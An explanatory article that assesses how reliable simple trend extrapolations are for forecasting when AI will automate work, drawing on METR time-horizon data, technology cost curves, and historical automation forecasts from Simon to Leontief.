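# How reliable are simple trend extrapolations for forecasting when AI will automate work?

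## What a trend extrapolation predicts and how it can be checked

A trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values of a quantity and extends it forward, without modelling what drives the quantity. People have used the method to forecast oil production, epidemics and the price of computer chips, and it is now a standard way of estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will take over human work. The best-known curve of this kind, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by the research non-profit METR, charts the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system is expected to complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extending the line to tasks that take a human a month of work is easy, but turning the result into a date for the automation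 of work requires several more assumptions, and an error in any of them moves the date.

### Three events that share a name

"Automation" can refer to technical feasibility, meaning that a machine can do a task to an acceptable standard, whether or not anyone uses it. It can also refer to adoption, meaning that the machine is in widespread use, or to a change in the number of people paid to do the work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

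A technology can be ready to use and save money long before it is widely adopted. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that cash machines were ready for ordinary use by the mid-1970s. A transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a human teller. Yet when Citibank spent $50 million on the machines in 1977, a reporter at a branch in Queens found most customers still queuing for the teller. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) dates the rapid rollout to the mid-1990s, about twenty years after the machines were ready.

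Teller jobs did not fall sharply when cash machines arrived. Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but cheaper branches led banks to open 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes imply only about 7% fewer urban tellers, despite a 35% cut per branch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* still put the national total at 607,960. The long decline started after 2010, and by 2025 the Bureau counted 339,200 tellers. Oks blames smartphones for removing the reason to visit a branch. The Bureau cites online banking and branch closures, but it also expects more capable cash machines to cut further jobs.

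Cash machines became feasible in the 1970s and were widely adopted in the 1990s, but bank teller jobs were lost in the 2010s, mostly because of a different technology. Even a perfect forecast in 1977 of the number of cash machines would not have predicted the number of tellers.

### How the line gives a date

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On a logarithmic scale each doubling adds the same height, so the curve becomes a straight line, and fitting it is ordinary linear regression. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write out the version METR uses:

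log *h* = β₀ + β₁*d*

Here *h* is a system's time horizon and *d* is its release date. The slope β₁ is the growth rate, and the doubling time *T* equals ln 2 divided by β₁. A slope of 0.099 per month, for example, gives a doubling time of seven months. To date a target, count the doublings between the present level and the target, then multiply by *T*:

months needed = *T* × log₂(target ÷ present level)

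Going from a system that handles 5-hour tasks to a successor that handles 167-hour tasks, roughly a working month, is a 33.4-fold increase, or just over five doublings. That would take about 35 months if task length doubles every seven months and about 20 if it doubles every four. A four-month doubling time is realistic. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that METR already suspected in its original report that task length had been doubling every three to five months since 2024.

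| Target, starting from 5 hours | Doublings | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 3.0 | 21 | 12 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5.1 | 35 | 20 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 8.6 | 61 | 35 |

The two rates give dates nine months apart for the working week and more than two years apart for the working year. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more for more distant targets, while an error in the starting level shifts every date by the same amount. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 that is 2.3 times the central estimate. That difference is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts every date by about eight months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Long-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on the doubling time and on whether it stays constant.

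### Why early data cannot show the bend

Nothing grows exponentially forever. Many processes follow an S-curve instead, which looks exponential at first, then passes a turning point and flattens towards a ceiling. The commonest S-curve, the logistic, obeys the equation

*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

where *k* is the growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is small next to *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to *y*′ = *ky*, which is pure exponential growth. Suppose the early doubling time is seven months. At a tenth of the ceiling it has stretched to 7.8 months, a change that would vanish into the noise of any AI benchmark. At half the ceiling it is 14 months, and by then the turning point has arrived.

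Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even infinitely many noise-free measurements could not distinguish one of these curves from another with a ceiling ten times higher if they were all taken below half the lower ceiling. Early data give a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about where growth stops.

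The number of cash machines per million people in the United States grew from 31 to 1,135 in the 25 years to 2000, doubling every 4.8 years on average. If that trend had continued, there would have been almost 10,000 per million by 2015, or about three million in all. Bessen's figure for 2015 is a little over 400,000, or roughly 1,250 per million, so the exponential extrapolation was about eight times too high after 15 years.

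Fitting an S-curve from the start tends to underestimate future growth. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves typically place the turning point close to the date of the forecast, whenever the forecast is made. In one of their cases, a paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 cases would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. A year later the count was at least ten times that. *Forecasting (2020)*, a long review of the forecasting field, describes the same bias, in which a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. It recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

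The same thing seems to have happened with AI. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data up to November 2025 and got a turning point of 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they had fitted it to minimise that error, while METR's line minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes near that value, its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. In December 2025, METR published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so models had probably passed that ceiling before the paper came out in February 2026.

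Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" technically true and an annoying talking point, and both descriptions are fair. The slogan does not include a date for the bend, and the data before the bend do not reveal one. An exponential fit assumes the bend will come after the forecast period, and defending or attacking that assumption requires knowledge beyond the trend data.

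### Four conditions for a correct date

If a forecaster uses a curve of AI ability to predict when some kind of work will be automated, four conditions must hold for the predicted date to be right. The trend must continue. The proxy measure, meaning the quantity on the chart, must track the real work. AI must become reliable and cheap enough for an employer to hand the work over. And adoption must follow at the speed the forecaster assumed.

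Whether a trend continues often depends on whether a new source of growth replaces one that is running out. Ge and colleagues model AI progress as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for the later training that taught them to reason step by step. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps climbing steeply until the last turning point, with the growth rate shrinking as each component levels off. On this view, a smooth exponential can come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that another will follow. Their two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts up to July 2026 and then diverge, so the choice of curve made little difference to forecasts for some months ahead.

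Time horizons can keep growing on trend without AI's ability to do real jobs keeping pace. METR lists reasons why an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can do everyone's job. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon can require different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though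 both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is convenient to measure but too low to be much use to an employer. On tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who cannot tell in advance which tasks it will get right has to check all of its work.

A stricter reliability requirement makes the forecast date later. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Under that assumption, the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. If a system's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, or two doublings shorter, its 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings shorter, about a hundredth of the 50% horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, AI would reach a given task length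 at 99% reliability almost four years after reaching it at 50%. This calculation relies on the far tail of a fitted curve, where nobody has good data. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. Cost can also delay automation. The cash machine was easily cheap enough, at a quarter of the teller's price, but a system that needs constant checking may not be.

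A curve of AI ability does not account for how quickly people adopt the technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while factories took decades to gain from electric motors. Another unknown in forecasting jobs is how much more of a service customers will buy once it gets cheaper. For bank tellers, this extra demand nearly offset the effect of ATMs on jobs.

### The rival methods

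An expert survey asks specialists or practised forecasters for dates or probabilities and combines their answers. Respondents can consider information that trend data leave out, such as signs that a research approach will soon stop producing progress or that a regulator will soon intervene. But their answers are sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues note that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of highly capable AI differed by 69 years. One description was of machines outperforming people at every task, and the other was of the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is justified because the second description includes adoption, but few economists would defend all of it.

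A structured model builds the forecast from stated causes, such as computing power, research effort or the cost of adoption, and gives each its own parameter. Forecasters can use it to estimate what happens if chip supply slows while research speeds up, which they cannot do with a fitted line. But the modeller must supply numbers nobody has measured well. In models that compare computing power with the human brain, modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades, according to Sarma and colleagues. A structured model may also contain several trend extrapolations, one for each input.

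### Scoring a forecast

The most direct test of a method is a hindcast, in which a forecaster fits the curve only to data from before a chosen past date, extends it and compares the result with what followed, then repeats this with other dates. The cash-machine calculation was a hindcast with a single cut-off, in 2000. A good fit to the earlier data doesn't show that a trend can be extrapolated, and some tests on held-out data don't either. Nguyen and Fithian scored their statistical models on tasks left out of the fit, which is a sound check on how well the models estimate each system's horizon. But the models don't use release dates, so the test doesn't show whether the trend over time will continue.

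The natural way to score a dated forecast is to compare its error in years with how far ahead the forecaster was looking. A five-year error is much worse on a ten-year forecast than on a forty-year one. If the event has still not happened, only the minimum error is known. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Writing in 2021, Sandberg and colleagues still saw no lasting decline, so even the late end of his range was at least 21 years too early.

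Direction matters as well as size, because a method that is always early can be corrected and one that scatters cannot. A projection by the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2010 to 2020 had teller jobs edging up from 560,000 to 567,300. In May 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 423,570. The projection was a third too high and had the wrong sign on the change. Its text had even named online and mobile banking as a drag on demand, so the cause was in view and the estimate of its strength was wrong. (The two counts come from different programmes, and the pandemic had just begun, so some of the gap may not be the forecast's fault.)

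Many forecasts come with a range, and these ranges can be tested for calibration. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of its 80% ranges will contain the outcome. A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. The test requires dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues conclude that the study of advanced AI does not have them. Such forecasts are available for older technologies, which have decades of recorded prices and output.

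## Technology cost curves tested against outcomes and experts

Manufactured goods are good for testing trend extrapolation because companies and governments have recorded their prices for decades. Several groups have run hindcasts on dozens of products, and one also checked expert predictions for the same products.

### Six formulas, 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly production figures and inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar power. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They ran hindcasts on each series from many starting years. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, so predicting double the true cost was penalised as much as predicting half of it.

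The formulas came from older theories about why costs fall. Moore's law began as a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, the cost of any product falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

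| Formula | What drives the cost | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright, mainly at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worst at long range |
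| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Erratic, so the researchers left it out of the ranking |

The five ranked formulas differed little, and the choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of formula did. The Nordhaus formula, which combines Moore's law with Wright's law, fitted past data well but forecast badly, as tends to happen when a formula has enough freedom to fit noise in the data.

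In the M-Competition of 1982, Spyros Makridakis compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. By the mid-1980s, evidence from general forecasting research already suggested that elaborate methods were barely more accurate than simple ones. Damping the trend, which means extending only part of it, did seem to help.

Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

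Moore's law and Wright's law did almost equally well because, for most products, they are nearly the same law. Suppose cost falls exponentially with time and cumulative production grows exponentially:

cost = *B* e^(−*at*)  and  *x* = *C* e^(*gt*)

Solving the production equation for *t* and putting the result into the cost equation makes cost proportional to *x*^(−*a*/*g*), which is Wright's law. Solar modules are a rough example. Their cost has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and production was doubling about every three years, so cost fell by about 27% with each doubling. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone whether time or production was driving the fall in cost.

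The two laws disagree when production speeds up or slows down. If solar production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculated in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that Wright's law should beat Moore's only when production growth fluctuates a lot. Growth mostly didn't fluctuate that much in their data on 51 products, and the two laws again performed about equally. Their test also favored Wright's law somewhat, because it used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

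Moore's law predicts cost from time alone, but Wright's law needs a forecast of production before it can give a date. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost of electric-vehicle batteries by 28%, and that production has grown by 60% a year. The paper forecasts a battery pack price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, against about $100 in 2024. Reaching $27 would take about four doublings, or six years at 60% growth. The 2050 forecast therefore has to assume that production growth slows well before then, and the date when the price reaches $27 depends on when that happens.

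### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out in advance how wrong an extrapolation ought to be. They treat the logarithm of a product's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the product is getting cheaper, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In a random walk, a shock in one year shifts every later year too, whereas in an ordinary trend line the next year returns to the line.

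The forecast takes the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead. If the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks pile up after the forecast date. Each adds *K*² to the variance of the error, so τ years add *K*²τ.
- The forecaster has estimated μ from only *m* noisy changes, so the estimate has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, and the variance by τ².

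Adding the two gives the expected squared error:

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With ten past changes, the typical error (the square root of this) is 2.7*K* at five years and 4.5*K* at ten. A longer record reduces the error. The ten-year figure is 5.5*K* with five past changes and 3.7*K* with thirty. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from misestimating the slope.

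To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, fitted each forecast to just six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The reason seems to be that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and set it to match the errors they had observed, so the overall size of the match is no surprise. It is more impressive that a single value worked for nearly all 20 horizons and for products as different as milk and memory chips. With this correction, the typical errors for ten past changes rise to about 3.6*K* at five years and 5.9*K* at ten. (A forecaster who also has to estimate *K* from those ten changes should add roughly another 13%.)

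Forecasting automation means forecasting a date, so errors in cost need to be converted into errors in time. If a product's log cost falls by 0.10 a year and the forecast of log cost is off by 0.67, the product will reach a given cost about 6.7 years early or late. The table does this conversion for some of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, using forecasts made ten years ahead from ten past changes. The errors come from the plain formula, which ignores runs of good and bad years. Accounting for those runs would make every error about a third larger.

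| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | *K* | Typical cost error | Typical date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.9 | 2 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 5.5 | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 41 | 4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 2.0 | 7 years |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | factor of 1.4 | 18 years |

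For technologies whose costs fall quickly, forecasts of the price are less accurate, but forecasts of when it will reach a given level are more accurate. A forecast for DNA sequencing could be wrong about the price by a factor of 41 and still predict the date to within about four years, because the cost falls fast enough to make up the difference in that time. A forecast for aluminium would be close on price but nearly useless for predicting when the price will reach a certain level.

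Farmer and Lafond also found that *K* rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. For a typical fast-improving technology, this implies a date error of around three and a half years on a ten-year forecast, or nearly five with the correction for runs. A forecaster with ten years of data should therefore expect to miss by about a third to a half of the lead time, even when the trend has no unusual break. This gives a rough baseline for dated forecasts of other kinds.

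Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules used 33 past price changes. Modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and continuing the trend gives about 15 cents in 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The extrapolations showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than they predicted, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

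The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, the last of which had risen in cost. The filter was applied to the full length of each series, including the years that the hindcasts went on to forecast. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled, which is the case that should most worry anyone forecasting automation, could therefore be excluded, although a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave it out.

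### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts' extra information makes their forecasts more accurate than extrapolation. They compared expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a central estimate and a range, with four simple models based on either Moore's law or Wright's law. Each method forecast 2019 costs from a date at most ten years earlier. The comparison covered six energy technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Union's research news service, lists as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water.

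*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, a climate research centre that took part in the work, reports that the models' central forecasts were closer to the real cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The gap was larger for the stated ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the models' ranges containing the outcome much more often than the experts' did. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

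Both methods were too pessimistic. In five of the six cases, the central forecast was higher than the 2019 cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as policies and markets pushed many clean technologies forward together. This shared change also weakens the test, because six technologies that all benefited from it are not six independent trials. They make a similar point and warn against concluding that models always beat experts.

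Other energy forecasts show the same pattern over longer periods. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which imply that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early. Wind experts also expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* suggests possible reasons, including competitive auctions, rapid growth in turbine size and low interest rates, but describes these as speculation. A price trend doesn't include these causes either, but it reflects the effects of similar past surprises.

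Structured models did no better on solar power. Global energy-economy models projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none of the projections reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, a drop of about four-fifths over the decade, compared with about a quarter under the average projection. Extending the 10% annual fall in solar module costs since 1980 would have been far closer, though still too low. Way, Ives and colleagues argue in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that energy models need updating to reflect the high probability of cheap renewables.

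Experts can also be too optimistic about technology. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They list herding and vested interests among the possible sources of bias in expert opinion, and vested interests can make forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic. Extrapolating nuclear costs would at least have shown them rising.

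Experts can still be useful if they are asked to describe a technology rather than forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024) for technologies too new to have a price history. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed, then estimated its rate of cost decline from how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When tested on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the method produced cost ranges that overlapped with the real costs by 83% to 100%.

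### Forecasts of events

Cost forecasts are easy to score. Forecasts that something will exist or happen by a certain date are closer to what people want to know about automation, but there is less evidence about their accuracy.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of past forecasts had affected their accuracy. Only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But expert forecasts had the most events that eventually came true. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be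 too early as too late, so there is no standard correction to apply.

This supports using trend extrapolation to predict when things will happen, with one reservation. People mostly use quantitative methods where they already have numerical data to extend, so the extrapolators may have been working on easier questions than the experts. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than the rest, for reasons that are unclear from the data.

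Judgement alone has a mixed record at long range. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later rated fewer than half of them good and timely, when "very likely" should mean well over half. By contrast, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) assessed several authors' forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 and found their accuracy "respectably high". It's hard to say which result is more typical, because each group of assessors judged correctness differently. The military study recommends continuous forecasting and assessment, and warns that this would work less well if different groups' scores could not be compared.

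Few studies properly test even plain trend extrapolation. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched the literature from 1990 to 2022 and read 327 articles in full. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data not used to fit the model.

### From a product's price to a worker's job

A machine becomes worth buying once it does a task more cheaply than a person. Farmer and Lafond show how to forecast when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose solar modules start at three times the cost of a rival whose price stays flat, and keep falling by 0.10 a year in log terms. The two costs would be equal after ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 years. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, with 33 past changes, gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20.

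If the flat price is a worker's wage, this is a forecast of when a machine will become cheaper than a worker. The uncertainty is wide even in good conditions, with three decades of prices and two products that people can easily compare. The forecast also covers only one step toward automation. Cash machines were cheap for twenty years before they were widely used.

Some of this evidence applies fairly directly to AI. The data include transistors and memory chips, which AI systems run on, and extrapolating the cost of computing hardware over a decade has a good track record. But none of the tests covered a measure of ability, so they don't show whether extrapolation can forecast what AI systems will be able to do with that hardware.

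The tests covered the costs of well-defined products. Nagy and colleagues accepted a data series only if the product kept the same function throughout and had at least ten years of both cost and production data with no gaps. A kilowatt-hour, for example, was the same thing in 1980 as in 2010. Some goods are harder to compare over time. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved so much that the price per set misses most of the progress. Office work is far harder to define than a television. A benchmark can keep its tasks fixed, but the tasks an employer needs done change with the business, and some of them change because of AI.

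AI's record is also short. METR's time-horizon series, described in the previous section, ran from 2019 to 2025 and contains only about six yearly changes. If AI ability followed the same kind of random walk as technology costs, a forecast two years ahead would have a typical error of 1.6*K*, with a quarter of the squared error coming from the uncertain slope. Ten years ahead, the error would be 5.2*K*, with more than 60% of its square coming from the slope. Testing more models each year wouldn't help much, because in a random walk the precision of the slope depends on how many years the record covers. Farmer and Lafond checked their formula only on costs, so these figures are an analogy, but they suggest that METR's curve is much better suited to forecasting the next couple of years than the 2030s.

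Forecasting how much of a technology people will use is even harder than forecasting its price. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They offered this as a rough perspective without error estimates, and noted that production seemed more likely than cost to deviate systematically from an exponential. Solar will fall far short of that share, although its price kept falling faster than the models predicted. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that the spread of small-scale equipment such as heat pumps and electric cars is hard to project because it depends on many non-technical factors that differ between countries, and because the records are often short. Tsai and colleagues left adoption out of their review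 because they were interested in what technologies can do.

None of the 62 series that Nagy and colleagues collected measures the number of workers, and neither do the ones that Farmer and Lafond used, so forecasters had to estimate the effect of machines on employment some other way.

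## Three forecasts of economy-wide automation, 1960 to 2013

Researchers have used several methods to forecast how automation would change work across a whole country. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon reasoned from early successes in AI. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin built a model of American industry. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne used a statistical classifier to estimate which occupations computers could take over. These forecasts are a useful comparison for trend extrapolation because none of them simply extended a curve.

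### Simon's twenty years

In the mid-1950s Simon and Allen Newell helped write Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next, because checking every possible proof would have taken far too long. Simon and Newell thought people solved problems in much the same way, so they expected computers to move on quickly to work that requires judgement. Myers, in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, quotes their claim that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity". Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes a lecture in which they said machines could already think, learn and create, and would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". They also predicted a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the reading list for the University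 at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*.

In the early 1960s Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. This was a forecast of technical feasibility. He had a handful of programs that solved problems with exact rules, but no measured trend in their improvement and no estimate of how much harder the rest of human work would be.

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Their error was three times the forecast's lead time, whereas Farmer and Lafond's work suggests an error of a third to a half of the lead time for ten-year cost forecasts. The deadline for Simon's broader forecast passed in the early 1980s, more than forty years ago, and machines still can't do much of the physical work that people do.

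Chess was also one of the easier targets. Nobody could write down the rules for tidying a room, but the rules of chess fit on a page, so programmers could make progress by using faster computers to search more moves.

### Why Simon expected people to keep their jobs

Simon did not think his forecast implied mass unemployment. He set out his reasons in a 1960 essay about what companies would be like in 1985. Langlois (2002) argues in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the essay's predictions held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

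The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 20 letters or clean 4 rooms, while a person can draft 2 letters or clean 2 rooms. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five letters for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If there are not enough machines to do everything, the person should clean rooms. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground to wherever they were needed.

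Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. If anyone can rent the machine for $1 an hour and it cleans four rooms in that time, each room costs 25 cents, so nobody will pay a person who cleans two rooms an hour more than 50 cents an hour. Simon's conclusion therefore depends on machines staying scarce or expensive compared with the work available.

It also depends on people wanting more goods and services as they get richer. Simon thought average family income would reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000, and that families would have no trouble spending it. The economist Robert Heilbroner mocked this in a review quoted in *Automation Anxiety* (2013). He extended Simon's 3% annual growth to get $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 a century on, and argued that demand would hit a ceiling first. Simon's income forecast, a trend extrapolation, was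 about twice the actual figure because incomes grew more slowly than 3% a year. But families did spend most of what they earned, and demand has not hit the ceiling Heilbroner predicted.

### The 1966 commission

The US Congress was worried enough about automation to set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, when unemployment was 5%. According to the New York Review of Books, the government's economic advisers considered 4% normal, and only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

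The commission looked at growth in output per hour of work, which had been about 2% a year in the decades before the end of the Second World War and about 3.2% since. If output per hour grows by 3.2% a year, the economy must grow just as fast to keep total hours of work steady, and faster to employ a growing workforce. The commission blamed the unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s on demand that had grown too slowly. It concluded that technological change had sped up but that no sharp break had occurred, and that one was unlikely in the next ten years.

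That forecast was right. Economic growth picked up in the late 1960s, unemployment fell to 3.5%, and the issue faded, as Michael Handel recounts in a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The commission's method was closer to trend extrapolation than Simon's, since it measured a rate of change and assumed that rate would not change suddenly. The commission also forecast only half as far ahead.

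### Leontief and Duchin's model

Concern about automation returned with cheap computers. In a 1982 *Scientific American* essay, described in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Leontief argued that machines were displacing workers and that the loss of those workers' purchasing power could hurt the economy. Leontief and Duchin studied the question in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986) using input-output analysis, the method that had won Leontief the 1973 Nobel prize in economics.

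An input-output model starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its own product. Call the table *A*, the list of industry outputs *x*, and the list of goods that go to final users *f*. Each industry has to supply other industries as well as final users:

*x* = *Ax* + *f*

Solving for output gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the whole supply chain, so an order for a car also counts the steel in the car and the coal used to make the steel. Another table, *L*, lists how many workers of each occupation each industry needs per unit of output. Employment by occupation is then *Lx*.

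The model represents automation as changes to the tables. Suppose an insurer needs four clerks and $50,000 of computing to produce $1 million of policies, and new software changes this to two clerks and $150,000 of computing. If the computer industry employs five people per $1 million of output, the extra $100,000 of computing creates half a job. The net saving is one and a half jobs, rather than the two a forecaster would count by looking only at the insurer.

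Leontief and Duchin modeled 89 industries and 53 occupations, and calculated how much machinery each industry would have to buy. They set household and government demand outside the model. They compared several scenarios with one in which industries kept the methods of 1980. In the scenario where computers spread quickly, the economy needed over 11 million fewer workers in 1990 and over 20 million fewer in 2000 to make the same goods, reductions of 8.5% and 11.7%.

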